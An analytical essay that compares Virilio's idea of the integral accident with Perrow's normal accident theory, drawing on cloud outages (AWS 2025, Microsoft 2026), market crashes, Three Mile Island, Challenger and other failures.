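Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies from data centres grouped into regions. Its largest region is in Northern Virginia. As of July 2026, AWS's published list showed 18 major disruptions since 2011, and 11 of them happened there.

The outage of October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The machines behind DynamoDB's name change all the time, so AWS automated the directory entries. A program called the Planner lists the machines to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the Planner's lists into effect. The three Enactors run in separate places so that the others can keep working if one fails.

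The sequence comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), which uses Pacific time.

1. Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the existing one, but by the time it finished, the check was out of date.
2. Meanwhile a faster Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
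3. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was by now the one in use. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, in a state that the automation couldn't repair.

From 11:48 pm, new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed. The failure required two Enactors to work on the same entry at once. AWS had installed the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable, and on most days they probably did, but they also made this failure possible, much as the lifeboats on the Eastland may have made its capsizing possible.

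Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 am and restored the directory by 2:25. But the outage lasted until 2:20 in the afternoon, because other services had developed problems that restoring the database did not fix. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a kind of lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires the DynamoDB database, so leases had been running out all night. When the database returned, EC2's management system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

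AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 they had restored all the leases. Then the system that connects new virtual computers to the network developed a backlog. Another system, which checks whether equipment is healthy, began testing new computers that had no working connection yet, so it repeatedly took sound equipment out of service and put it back. At 9:36, as part of the repair, the engineers switched off the automatic removal, which was meant as a safety measure.

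No single value of *R* describes all this. A service that had to start new virtual computers was very likely to fail, but virtual computers already running kept working throughout. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell out of sync with the data in Virginia. The regions were not completely separate, however. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, another Amazon database, couldn't log in anywhere in the world, because a defect made logins depend on Northern Virginia.

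The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* estimates that thousands of sites and apps crashed or worked badly during the outage, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop. For most of their users, this was an inconvenience rather than a catastrophe.

### Larger outages in 2026

By some measures, Microsoft had a larger outage on 12 and 13 November 2026. Its email service failed, and Outlook, Teams and other programs that rely on it stopped working properly. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), the outage lasted 24 hours and resulted from a combination of a hidden Windows defect, a surge of traffic as Teams switched to a backup, and gateway machines that were offline. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems.

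The effects were widespread but fairly mild. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), British police forces couldn't receive crime reports online, pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late, and the Indian airlines IndiGo and Air India had trouble with email but kept flying. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, estimated the insured losses, which are only part of the total cost, at $300 million to $500 million.

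CityNews describes reports of trouble rising as people in Asia and then Europe started work. This fits poorly with Virilio's claim that people now live in global time instead of local time. The service was failing worldwide, but much of the harm in each place began when people started work in the morning. An office in London had hours of warning from other countries, though it could do little to prepare beyond arranging to use the telephone.

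Other systems failed within the same few weeks. A power problem at a London data centre disrupted Google's cloud on 20 October and stopped card payments at the bank Revolut across Europe. On 13 November American aviation authorities replaced a router, overloaded a system and had to stop departures across the country. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments three days later. CityNews doubts that these failures happened "at once" in any meaningful sense, since they had different causes.

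Outages are more likely to cluster by coincidence than it seems. Financial Express cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. If outages occur independently at that rate, the chance of two or more in any given three-week period is roughly one in three. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, rather than to attacks. A cluster of outages with separate causes can be very disruptive, but it does not meet the criterion of a shared cause.

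### Feedback faster than people

People can prevent serious harm only if the time they need to notice and stop a failure is shorter than the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. CrowdStrike responded in 78 minutes, which was quick for a large company, but a computer that had received the file suffered serious harm within moments.

The speed of a failure relative to the response matters most when the failure grows by feedback, meaning that its effects strengthen its cause. If the failure doubles every *d* minutes and people take *r* minutes to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) in the meantime. With a 20-minute response, a failure that doubles once a day grows by only 1 percent, but one that doubles every minute grows about a millionfold. Cutting the response time to 10 minutes limits the second failure's growth to about a thousandfold. Responding faster is therefore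 more valuable when a failure grows quickly, but there is a limit to how fast people can respond.

Markets are prone to this kind of feedback because a falling price can be a reason to sell. In the 1980s many American pension funds used portfolio insurance. The further share prices fell, the more index futures a fund would sell. These are contracts whose value depends on a whole group of shares. Selling them can protect one fund, but when many funds sell together, they push down the price of the futures. Other traders then buy the cheap futures and sell the shares, which lowers share prices and leads the funds to sell again.

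On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Virilio blamed the crash on program trading, which included portfolio insurance and the trades that linked futures to shares. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), examined timed records of the trades and concluded that the supposed cascade of selling was at most a brief technical adjustment, and that it resulted from a change in what investors thought shares were worth rather than causing that change.

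The regulator had a reason to defend the futures markets, since it supervised them. But share prices fell even further that month in Australia, which had hardly any computerised trading. Program trading can't explain the whole crash, though it may well have made the American part faster and deeper.

The fall also took a whole trading day, which gave people time to act, and many sold. The exchanges responded the following year with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across the market after a large fall. The pause gives investors time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive.

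### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 computers were making many of the trades that people had once made on exchange floors. On the afternoon of 6 May, prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, dates the start of the crash to 2:32 pm in New York, when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

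A volume target is supposed to stop a large seller from overwhelming the market. *The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, reports trading of about 2.4 million contracts a day over the previous three days. At 9 percent of that volume, the sale would have taken about a third of a trading day, but on 6 May the program finished in about 20 minutes.

The selling algorithm could sell so fast because trading volume no longer showed how many people wanted to buy. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second and avoid holding anything for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of them among more than 15,000 traders in the E-mini that day. These firms soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but their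 net holdings grew by only about 200.

These trades raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's program sold more as the volume rose. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If traders passed each contract on once more in that same minute, the volume would double and the program would sell 9,000, still with no new buyers. The regulators compared the trading among algorithms to a game of hot potato.

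At 2:45:28 the price dropped by 12.75 points in half a second, on sales of only about 1,100 contracts. The last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, while a person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to a light coming on. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

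The five-second pause was too short for much human deliberation, but it interrupted the selling and let orders collect on both sides. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with attracting the orders that led to the recovery. The company was praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices, but the timing supports its explanation.

The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms traded shares using programs that stopped trading when prices moved abnormally. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders, which dealers had posted at a cent because the rules required them to quote a price to buy. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly sold for one cent.

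By about 3 pm most shares had returned to reasonable prices. The exchanges and regulators cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those before the collapse. The E-mini ended the day down about 3 percent.

Researchers still disagree about the causes of the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their usual behaviour during the crash, which suggests that normal trading can amplify a large sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the market on the day of the crash and on other days. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Many economists doubt that he had much effect on the crash, but if he did, it was only partly an accident, because fraud contributed to it.

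### How close these failures came

The recent cases compare as follows on the five criteria for an integral accident.

| Event | Shared cause | Breadth of harm | Simultaneous? | Time to intervene? | Help from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Linked markets and programs | American share and futures prices | Nearly, within minutes | Too little for people, enough for an automatic halt | Yes, returning buyers |
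| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One faulty file | Airlines, hospitals, banks and others in many countries | Yes, within 78 minutes | None once a computer had the file | Yes, technicians and unaffected computers |
| AWS, 2025 | One empty directory entry, then a cascade | Thousands of online services | At first, then in stages | None at first, hours later on | Yes, engineers and other regions |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Linked faults in one email service | Organisations in 74 countries and territories | Partly, as working days began | Some, for people who could switch to other channels | Yes, telephones and other email services |

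The 1987 crash reached much further than the Flash Crash, but it was slower, and central banks could help. The CrowdStrike outage comes closest to what Virilio described. It struck many countries and many parts of life in little more than an hour, and nobody could act in time to save the computers that had received the file. But the great majority of Windows computers kept working, so it didn't affect most of the people who depended on Windows, let alone the whole world.

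### Whether the brakes refute Virilio

Steve Matthewman treats the Flash Crash as evidence against Virilio. Engineers had anticipated a sudden collapse in the futures market and built a mechanism fast enough to stop it, the authorities cancelled the worst trades, and prices recovered the same day. Matthewman is right about what happened, and his account corrects Virilio's habit of writing as if people could only watch a fast system fail.

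Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies financial markets, gives a reason to doubt another part of Virilio's theory, that instant transmission had abolished distance. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), MacKenzie describes firms that pay to keep their computers in the same building as an exchange's, and others that send prices between Chicago and New Jersey by microwave, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre. Light needs about four milliseconds to cover that distance in a straight line, and a signal in a cable needs more than six. The E-mini therefore fell its last six points in less time than a cable would have needed to carry the news to New Jersey.

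Distance matters more to these firms than it did to people trading by telephone, so MacKenzie's point refutes Virilio's claim that distance has disappeared. It is a weaker objection to his worry about time, because a delay of a few milliseconds can decide which computer trades first but is too short for a person to intervene.

A defender of Virilio can reply to Matthewman that the recovery depended on features that might have been absent. The futures market had a five-second halt, but individual shares had nothing comparable. The market-wide circuit breakers from the 1980s were not triggered, because they required a fall of at least 10 percent and the Dow fell by about 9. The collapse also happened more than an hour before the close. If it had happened at 3:55 pm, many shares might have ended the day at absurd prices, and traders in Asia would have started a few hours later without knowing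 which prices to trust. Buyers also still had money, which many might have lacked in the autumn of 2008.

This reply is reasonable, but it is less convincing if a defender can use it for every accident, since any disaster would have been worse without the things that limited it. It is strongest where the helpful feature was a matter of luck, like the time of day, and weakest where people had designed the feature to limit harm, like the halt. Regulators also responded to the gaps by introducing trading halts for individual shares within weeks, and they later lowered the first market-wide threshold from 10 percent to 7. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, American exchanges halted the whole market four times in ten days, and trading resumed each time.

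Trading halts can also make market falls worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its share markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed them twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended it. Traders who expect a market to close have a reason to sell before it does, so the rule may have hastened the falls it was supposed to stop. A five-second pause gives them much less reason to rush, because they can soon trade again.

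Similar safeguards are useful outside finance. After the October outage, AWS said it would limit how much equipment its automatic health checks could remove at once. A check could still be wrong, but the limit would keep it from removing too much working equipment before an engineer could notice.

The reply on Virilio's behalf is strongest when a failure disables the tools that people need to repair it. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could make further progress, because those tools needed the database that had failed. Facebook had a worse version of this problem in October 2021, when a mistake during maintenance cut its data centres off from the internet for about six hours. The same mistake disabled many of the tools its engineers normally used, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where measures to keep intruders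 out slowed them down.

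## Normal accident theory and Virilio's thesis compared

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when programs that each worked roughly as their makers intended interfered with one another in a way nobody had foreseen. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of this kind "normal accidents" in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published a year after Virilio's *Pure War*. Like Virilio, he thought some accidents belong to a technology and aren't just bad luck, but he applied this to only some technologies and gave reasons for his choice.

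### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) restates the theory, starting from the premise that nothing people design, build or run can be perfect. Engineers know this, so they add alarms and spares. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer anticipated, which gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system also has no slack, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is an inescapable part of the system, even if it is very rare.

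Normal accident theory depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways operators neither expect nor see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a later stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can appear as an odd temperature elsewhere. Perrow called the opposite linearity. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Tight coupling means there is no slack. Operators can't delay or reorder the steps, and they have few substitutes for whatever fails.

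A system can have either property without the other, which gives a grid with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

A dam's failure is easy to understand but almost impossible to halt. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class or the students can wait. Only systems with both unexpected interactions and failures that are hard to halt, such as nuclear plants, are prone to normal accidents.

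A example with invented numbers shows why interactions matter more than parts. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each is independently faulty on one day in a thousand. Any two parts are then faulty together on one day in a million. If every part can affect every other, there are 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that it causes an accident when both parts are faulty, the plant has about 50 dangerous pairs and an accident about once in 55 years. An industry with 400 such plants would have about seven accidents a year. But if each part affects only the next one, there are 999 pairs, most plants have no dangerous pair, and the whole industry has an accident about once in 70 years.

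Engineers could stop the accidents by removing each of the fifty dangerous pairs after it causes trouble, as long as changes to the plant don't create new pairs just as fast. Perrow partly conceded this when he wrote that almost all systems that began in the dangerous cell had become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might do so in time.

Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both the central control that tightly coupled systems need and the local control that complex systems need. A tightly coupled system needs a quick, coordinated response, and only people at the top can see the whole system. When a system is complex, though, only the operators closest to the trouble can work out what is happening. He found that designers and managers of dangerous systems usually erred towards central control because they preferred it.

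### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when four failures combined within a few minutes.

1. Workers were trying to clear a blocked water filter. Moisture leaked into an air line that controlled some valves, and the pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped.
2. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A tag hanging from a switch hid one of the lights that would have shown this.
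3. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives much the same account but says the relief valve failed to open. That would have trapped pressure in the reactor, whereas the valve actually stuck open and let coolant drain out.

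Meanwhile, emergency pumps were forcing more water in. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into a tank whose gauge the operators used to judge how full the system was. The gauge therefore read too high, even though the system had too little water. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water. More than two hours into the accident, a new arrival realised that the relief valve was open, and the crew blocked the leak. Over half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

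Perrow points out that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in the indicator light, a new safety device. He thought it unfair to blame people who had done what they were trained to do.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that Three Mile Island wasn't a normal accident. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

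Downer replies to objections of this kind that nothing distinguishes a warning from ordinary mess until after the accident, since a nuclear plant always has a few stuck valves and hidden lights. But in this case an engineer picked out the warning beforehand, so Hopkins seems to be right. Downer also says that the same combination of failures might never recur at that plant in ten thousand years. That is plausible for all four failures together, but the two events that caused most of the damage, the stuck valve and the decision to cut back the water, had occurred together eighteen months earlier.

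### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* describes them as complex systems that did risky work under time pressure and were, at their best, nearly free of error. The researchers' approach, which became known as high-reliability theory, attributes this record to constant training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level.

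The researchers' answer to the dilemma about control was that the best organisations switched between structures of authority for routine work, busy periods and emergencies. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees danger on the deck can stop a landing. Central and local control are therefore compatible as long as everyone knows when to switch. This works less well if nobody realises that an emergency has begun, which was the operators' problem at Three Mile Island.

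Perrow could reply that air traffic control became safer partly because it was no longer both complex and tightly coupled, the combination his theory treats as dangerous. He notes that narrow routes and rules on the distance between planes had loosened its coupling. This explains the safety record well, but if the theory's defenders reclassify every safe system as linear or loosely coupled, no safe system can count as evidence against the theory.

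The political scientist Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high-reliability theory on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). It was a fair test for high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, but Sagan found a long series of near misses.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

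Sagan also found safety measures that created new dangers. The United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack or a fault was responsible. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

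According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate and added two reasons to expect accidents. People in such organisations can understand only part of what happens, and groups within them protect their own interests, even when that means learning nothing from a mistake. A high-reliability theorist could answer that all the near misses ended safely, but the officer at Volk Field was improvising, and it would be rash to count on that every time. Sagan's evidence refutes the claim that a good organisation can eliminate dangerous interactions, but not the weaker claim that it has fewer of them, since he had no badly run nuclear superpower for comparison whose archives were as open to him.

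### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both have the wrong starting point. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes them for narrow definitions, ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the high-reliability researchers' conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

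A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm. A system can therefore be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. In December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander was descending towards Mars when its legs unfolded. The jolt probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as a touchdown, and the engines shut off about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software had both met their written requirements. Leveson told the magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Perrow's theory explains how small failures combine, so it does not easily explain an accident in which no part failed.

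Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She lists the conditions that a system must never violate, then looks for ways they could go unenforced. At Three Mile Island, one condition was that water must always cover the core, but the operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. An analyst could have noticed the missing gauge without predicting any of the four failures.

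This is a serious objection to Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. He is right that nobody can foresee every combination of faults, but many combinations lead to the same few dangerous conditions, and designers can guard against those. Perrow's best reply is that nobody can be sure the list of conditions is complete, and that every added gauge can itself mislead an operator, as the new indicator light did.

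Leveson and colleagues also reasonably object that Perrow's categories are ambiguous. His chart places assembly lines among the loosely coupled systems. Downer, who is sympathetic to Perrow, calls them tightly coupled because a single stoppage halts the whole line. If two careful scholars classify such a familiar system differently, the chart can offer only rough guidance on a new one.

In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons ?*, Le Coze (2015) judged the technological determinism of Perrow's book too narrow to explain accidents that have social causes, and thought a second message in the book was arguably its most valuable contribution. He later developed this into a reading of "one book, two theses" in *Post Normal Accident* and added a chapter on "errors from the top". The second thesis seems to be about organisations and power. Perrow did write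 about companies that cut corners to raise production, and about investigators who blame operators because redesigning the plant would cost more.

Perrow's two theses are easy to confuse. *Explaining technology failure*, an essay on the sociology of disasters, cites him for the view that disasters often result from defects in organisations. This is his second thesis, which covers many more accidents than his first and makes them look preventable. His first thesis concerns normal accidents, and in the purest kind, as he describes it, nobody did anything seriously wrong.

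### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer accepts that some accidents are unavoidable but thinks Perrow identified only one kind. On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out and killed. A single structure had failed through metal fatigue, which engineers had studied for more than a century. In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, which careful people can prevent.

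Boeing's engineers had divided the plane's skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them, so that a tear would open one small flap and release the air harmlessly. They expected the design to withstand cracks up to 40 inches long. To test it, they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin tore as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the plane's lifetime, and found no major cracks.

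But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha plane dated from 1969 and had spent its life in warm, salty air. Flaws in the glue let salt water seep between the metal sheets and corrode them. Tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. No test can reproduce every condition of use, so some false beliefs will always survive testing. Epistemic accidents are most likely in highly innovative systems, where engineers have the least experience. They also tend to recur until somebody finds the false belief. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke up within four months before investigators learned that stress was building up at the corners of the windows.

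The Flight 243 accident was probably more avoidable than Downer claims. Investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and a passenger later said that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Better inspection might well have kept the plane on the ground. But inspectors also relied on the belief that a crack would grow slowly and that the straps would contain it, and it took an accident to disprove this.

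Downer's account supports Virilio's thesis more than Perrow's does. Virilio said that the accident reveals the substance, and that each new technology brings its own accident. According to Downer, engineers learned almost nothing about valves from the accident at Three Mile Island, but they learned something about aluminium from Flight 243 that successful flights had not revealed. New materials bring new accidents because engineers have to give up decades of knowledge about the old materials. This explains why Virilio's remark is often true of innovations and much less true of technologies people have used for a century.

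Downer overstates the contrast when he says there is little to learn from normal accidents. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry spent heavily on refits, and the near misses suggest that the risk at its plants fell about a hundredfold. The industry learned a great deal about training and control rooms, though perhaps little about valves.

### Virilio and Perrow point by point

The two theories differ on most of the questions that a theory of accidents should answer.

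| Question | Virilio | Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| What has the accident? | An invention | A system, including its operators |
| Why is it inevitable? | It comes with the invention | Small failures eventually combine in an unforeseen way |
| Which technologies are exempt? | None | Those that are linear or loosely coupled |
| What part does speed play? | It is the main danger | It is dangerous when it leaves no slack |
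| How far does the accident reach? | Eventually, the whole world | Usually one system and the people near it |
| What is the remedy? | To study and exhibit accidents | To simplify, loosen, shrink or abandon the system |
| What could refute the claim? | Hardly anything, in its broadest form | Complex, tightly coupled systems proving no more accident-prone than others |

Perrow analyzes systems rather than inventions, so he can compare two versions of the same technology. He reports that Canadian reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving, but far less efficient, than American ones, which engineers had scaled up from a smaller naval design. Virilio ties the accident to the invention itself, so his thesis implies only that both kinds of reactor bring the nuclear accident with them.

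Perrow's theory exempts dams from normal accidents because their failures are preventable in principle, but that doesn't mean anyone will prevent them. The Banqiao dam failure killed far more people than any nuclear plant has. A government that used Perrow's grid to decide which technologies to worry about would overlook some of the deadliest. Virilio avoids this mistake by exempting nothing, but his thesis doesn't help a government decide where to start.

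Perrow and Virilio both thought that accidents become unstoppable when people run out of time. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that an unexpected combination of failures doesn't become a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem first. But the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still didn't understand what was wrong. Tight coupling reduces the time available, and complexity increases the time people need. Virilio wrote almost entirely about the first effect. Operators can also lose control of a slow system if it is confusing enough, and the worst case is a system that is both fast and confusing, like the market in the Flash Crash.

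Speed can also mean the pace of innovation. *System safety* (2018) lists the fast pace of technological change and a reduced ability to learn from experience among Leveson's reasons for treating safety as a property of whole systems. If engineers replace a design every two years, they may never see how the old one fails in its tenth year. This supports Virilio's worry about speed better than most of his own arguments do, because it doesn't depend on anything travelling at the speed of light.

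Perrow became more cautious about how far accidents reach after the 1984 leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated 4,000 to 30,000 people. He observed that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a similar disaster, but only the one in Bhopal had. Besides a leak, a catastrophe requires the right wind, a crowd of people nearby and no warning. The American government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but none became a catastrophe.

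Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because even after 17 harmless releases, the chance that the next one will be catastrophic could still be about 16 percent. But his point applies to Virilio, who often moved directly from what an accident could do to what it would do.

*Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* extends Perrow's theory to whole societies and compares Chernobyl with global warming. Cars, roads, suburbs and oil supplies depend on one another in such complex ways that changing any of them is hard, even though the links are looser than in a reactor. Global warming is an accident on Virilio's scale, but a slow one that scientists predicted more than a century ago. The essay also calls Chernobyl a normal accident, though Perrow did not, because he blamed it on large, avoidable mistakes.

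Such disagreements make the theory hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without accidents can't disprove it, since an accident may still happen. The theory also becomes circular if people call a system complex because it had a surprising accident. Measuring complexity before counting accidents avoids this. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured both of his properties and supported his theory, although complex plants also tend to be large, so they have more pipes that could leak.

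Perrow also made predictions that could fail, and some did. In the encyclopedia entry he wrote that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis", most of them preventable. The International Air Transport Association counted one fatal airline accident in 2023. This doesn't refute the claim that aircraft can have normal accidents, but it shows that the claim is little help in predicting how many accidents to expect. Virilio's general thesis has the same weakness, and he never proposed a measurement that would help.

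### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, one a backup for the other, should have sealed the joint, but the morning was freezing, and the cold made both rings too stiff to close the gap as the joint flexed.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 12 degrees Celsius. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. *Explaining technology failure* reports that the statistician Edward Tufte blamed poor communication of the evidence, while Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, blamed a hierarchy in which engineers deferred too much to the people deciding on the launch.

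Perrow counts space missions among the systems prone to normal accidents, but he didn't consider the Challenger disaster one, because a part failed in a way that its own engineers had predicted. He blamed the disaster on large mistakes and called it clearly avoidable. A 1996 study of the launch decision by the sociologist Diane Vaughan made this harder to accept. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules. Earlier boosters had come back with damaged rings, and each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable, so the mistake didn't look large to those involved. Still, several engineers recognised it the night before the launch, which is why "avoidable" seems right.

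Virilio gave two conflicting explanations of the Challenger explosion. In his 1986 article, written before the presidential commission reported, he blamed NASA's "complacency". It was a good guess. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 missions. Ten years after the article, in a passage that Featherstone quotes, Virilio told Petit that the explosion revealed "the original accident of the engine", like the wreck of the first ocean liner. Better managers could have prevented an accident caused by complacency, but they could only have postponed one that belonged to the shuttle itself.

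The two verdicts are compatible if complacency caused an accident that the shuttle had made possible. For that to be true, the shuttle must have had a danger that earlier spacecraft lacked. The crew's position is a better candidate than the leaking joint, because unmanned rockets had used boosters with similar joints since the 1960s. Apollo astronauts had travelled in a capsule on top of the rocket, with a small escape rocket that could pull them clear. In 1983 a similar device saved two Soviet cosmonauts when their rocket caught fire on the launch pad. The shuttle's crew sat beside the fuel tank and the boosters and had no way to escape while the boosters burned.

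The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports this interpretation. By then NASA had redesigned the joints, and they held. But foam fell from the fuel tank and broke a hole in the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated during re-entry. Falling foam could not have hit a capsule that sat above the tank. The two accidents involved different parts and came seventeen years apart, but the orbiter's position beside the tank made each of them either possible or deadlier.

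Perrow is right about why Challenger exploded that morning, and Virilio's first verdict agrees with him. Virilio's second verdict is useful for understanding why a failed seal killed everyone on board and why fixing the seal didn't make the shuttle safe. But he never mentioned where the crew sat, and his phrase about an original accident explains nothing without the engineering details.

### Concentration and the reach of accidents

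Perrow once expected an accident much like Virilio's integral accident. In a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he called the Y2K problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so computers all over the world might take 2000 for 1900 and fail within the same day. Hardly anything serious happened. Perrow gave some of the credit to repairs by companies and governments, but also admitted that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought."

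The second explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because countries that had spent little on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. Perrow went on to suggest that a society may be less like a hard-wired grid than a web, in which people work around failures in ways no engineer had planned. This is a strong objection to the integral accident, and Virilio never answered it. It also moved Perrow's position further from Virilio's.

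Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) brought them closer again. In a passage that Matthewman quotes, Perrow wrote that natural, industrial and deliberate disasters had all increased in the United States. His main concern was now the concentration of dangerous chemicals, of people in places that flood, and of economic power, including Microsoft's hold on the software market. Concentration can make a failure enormous without any surprising interaction, because too many people depend on the thing that fails.

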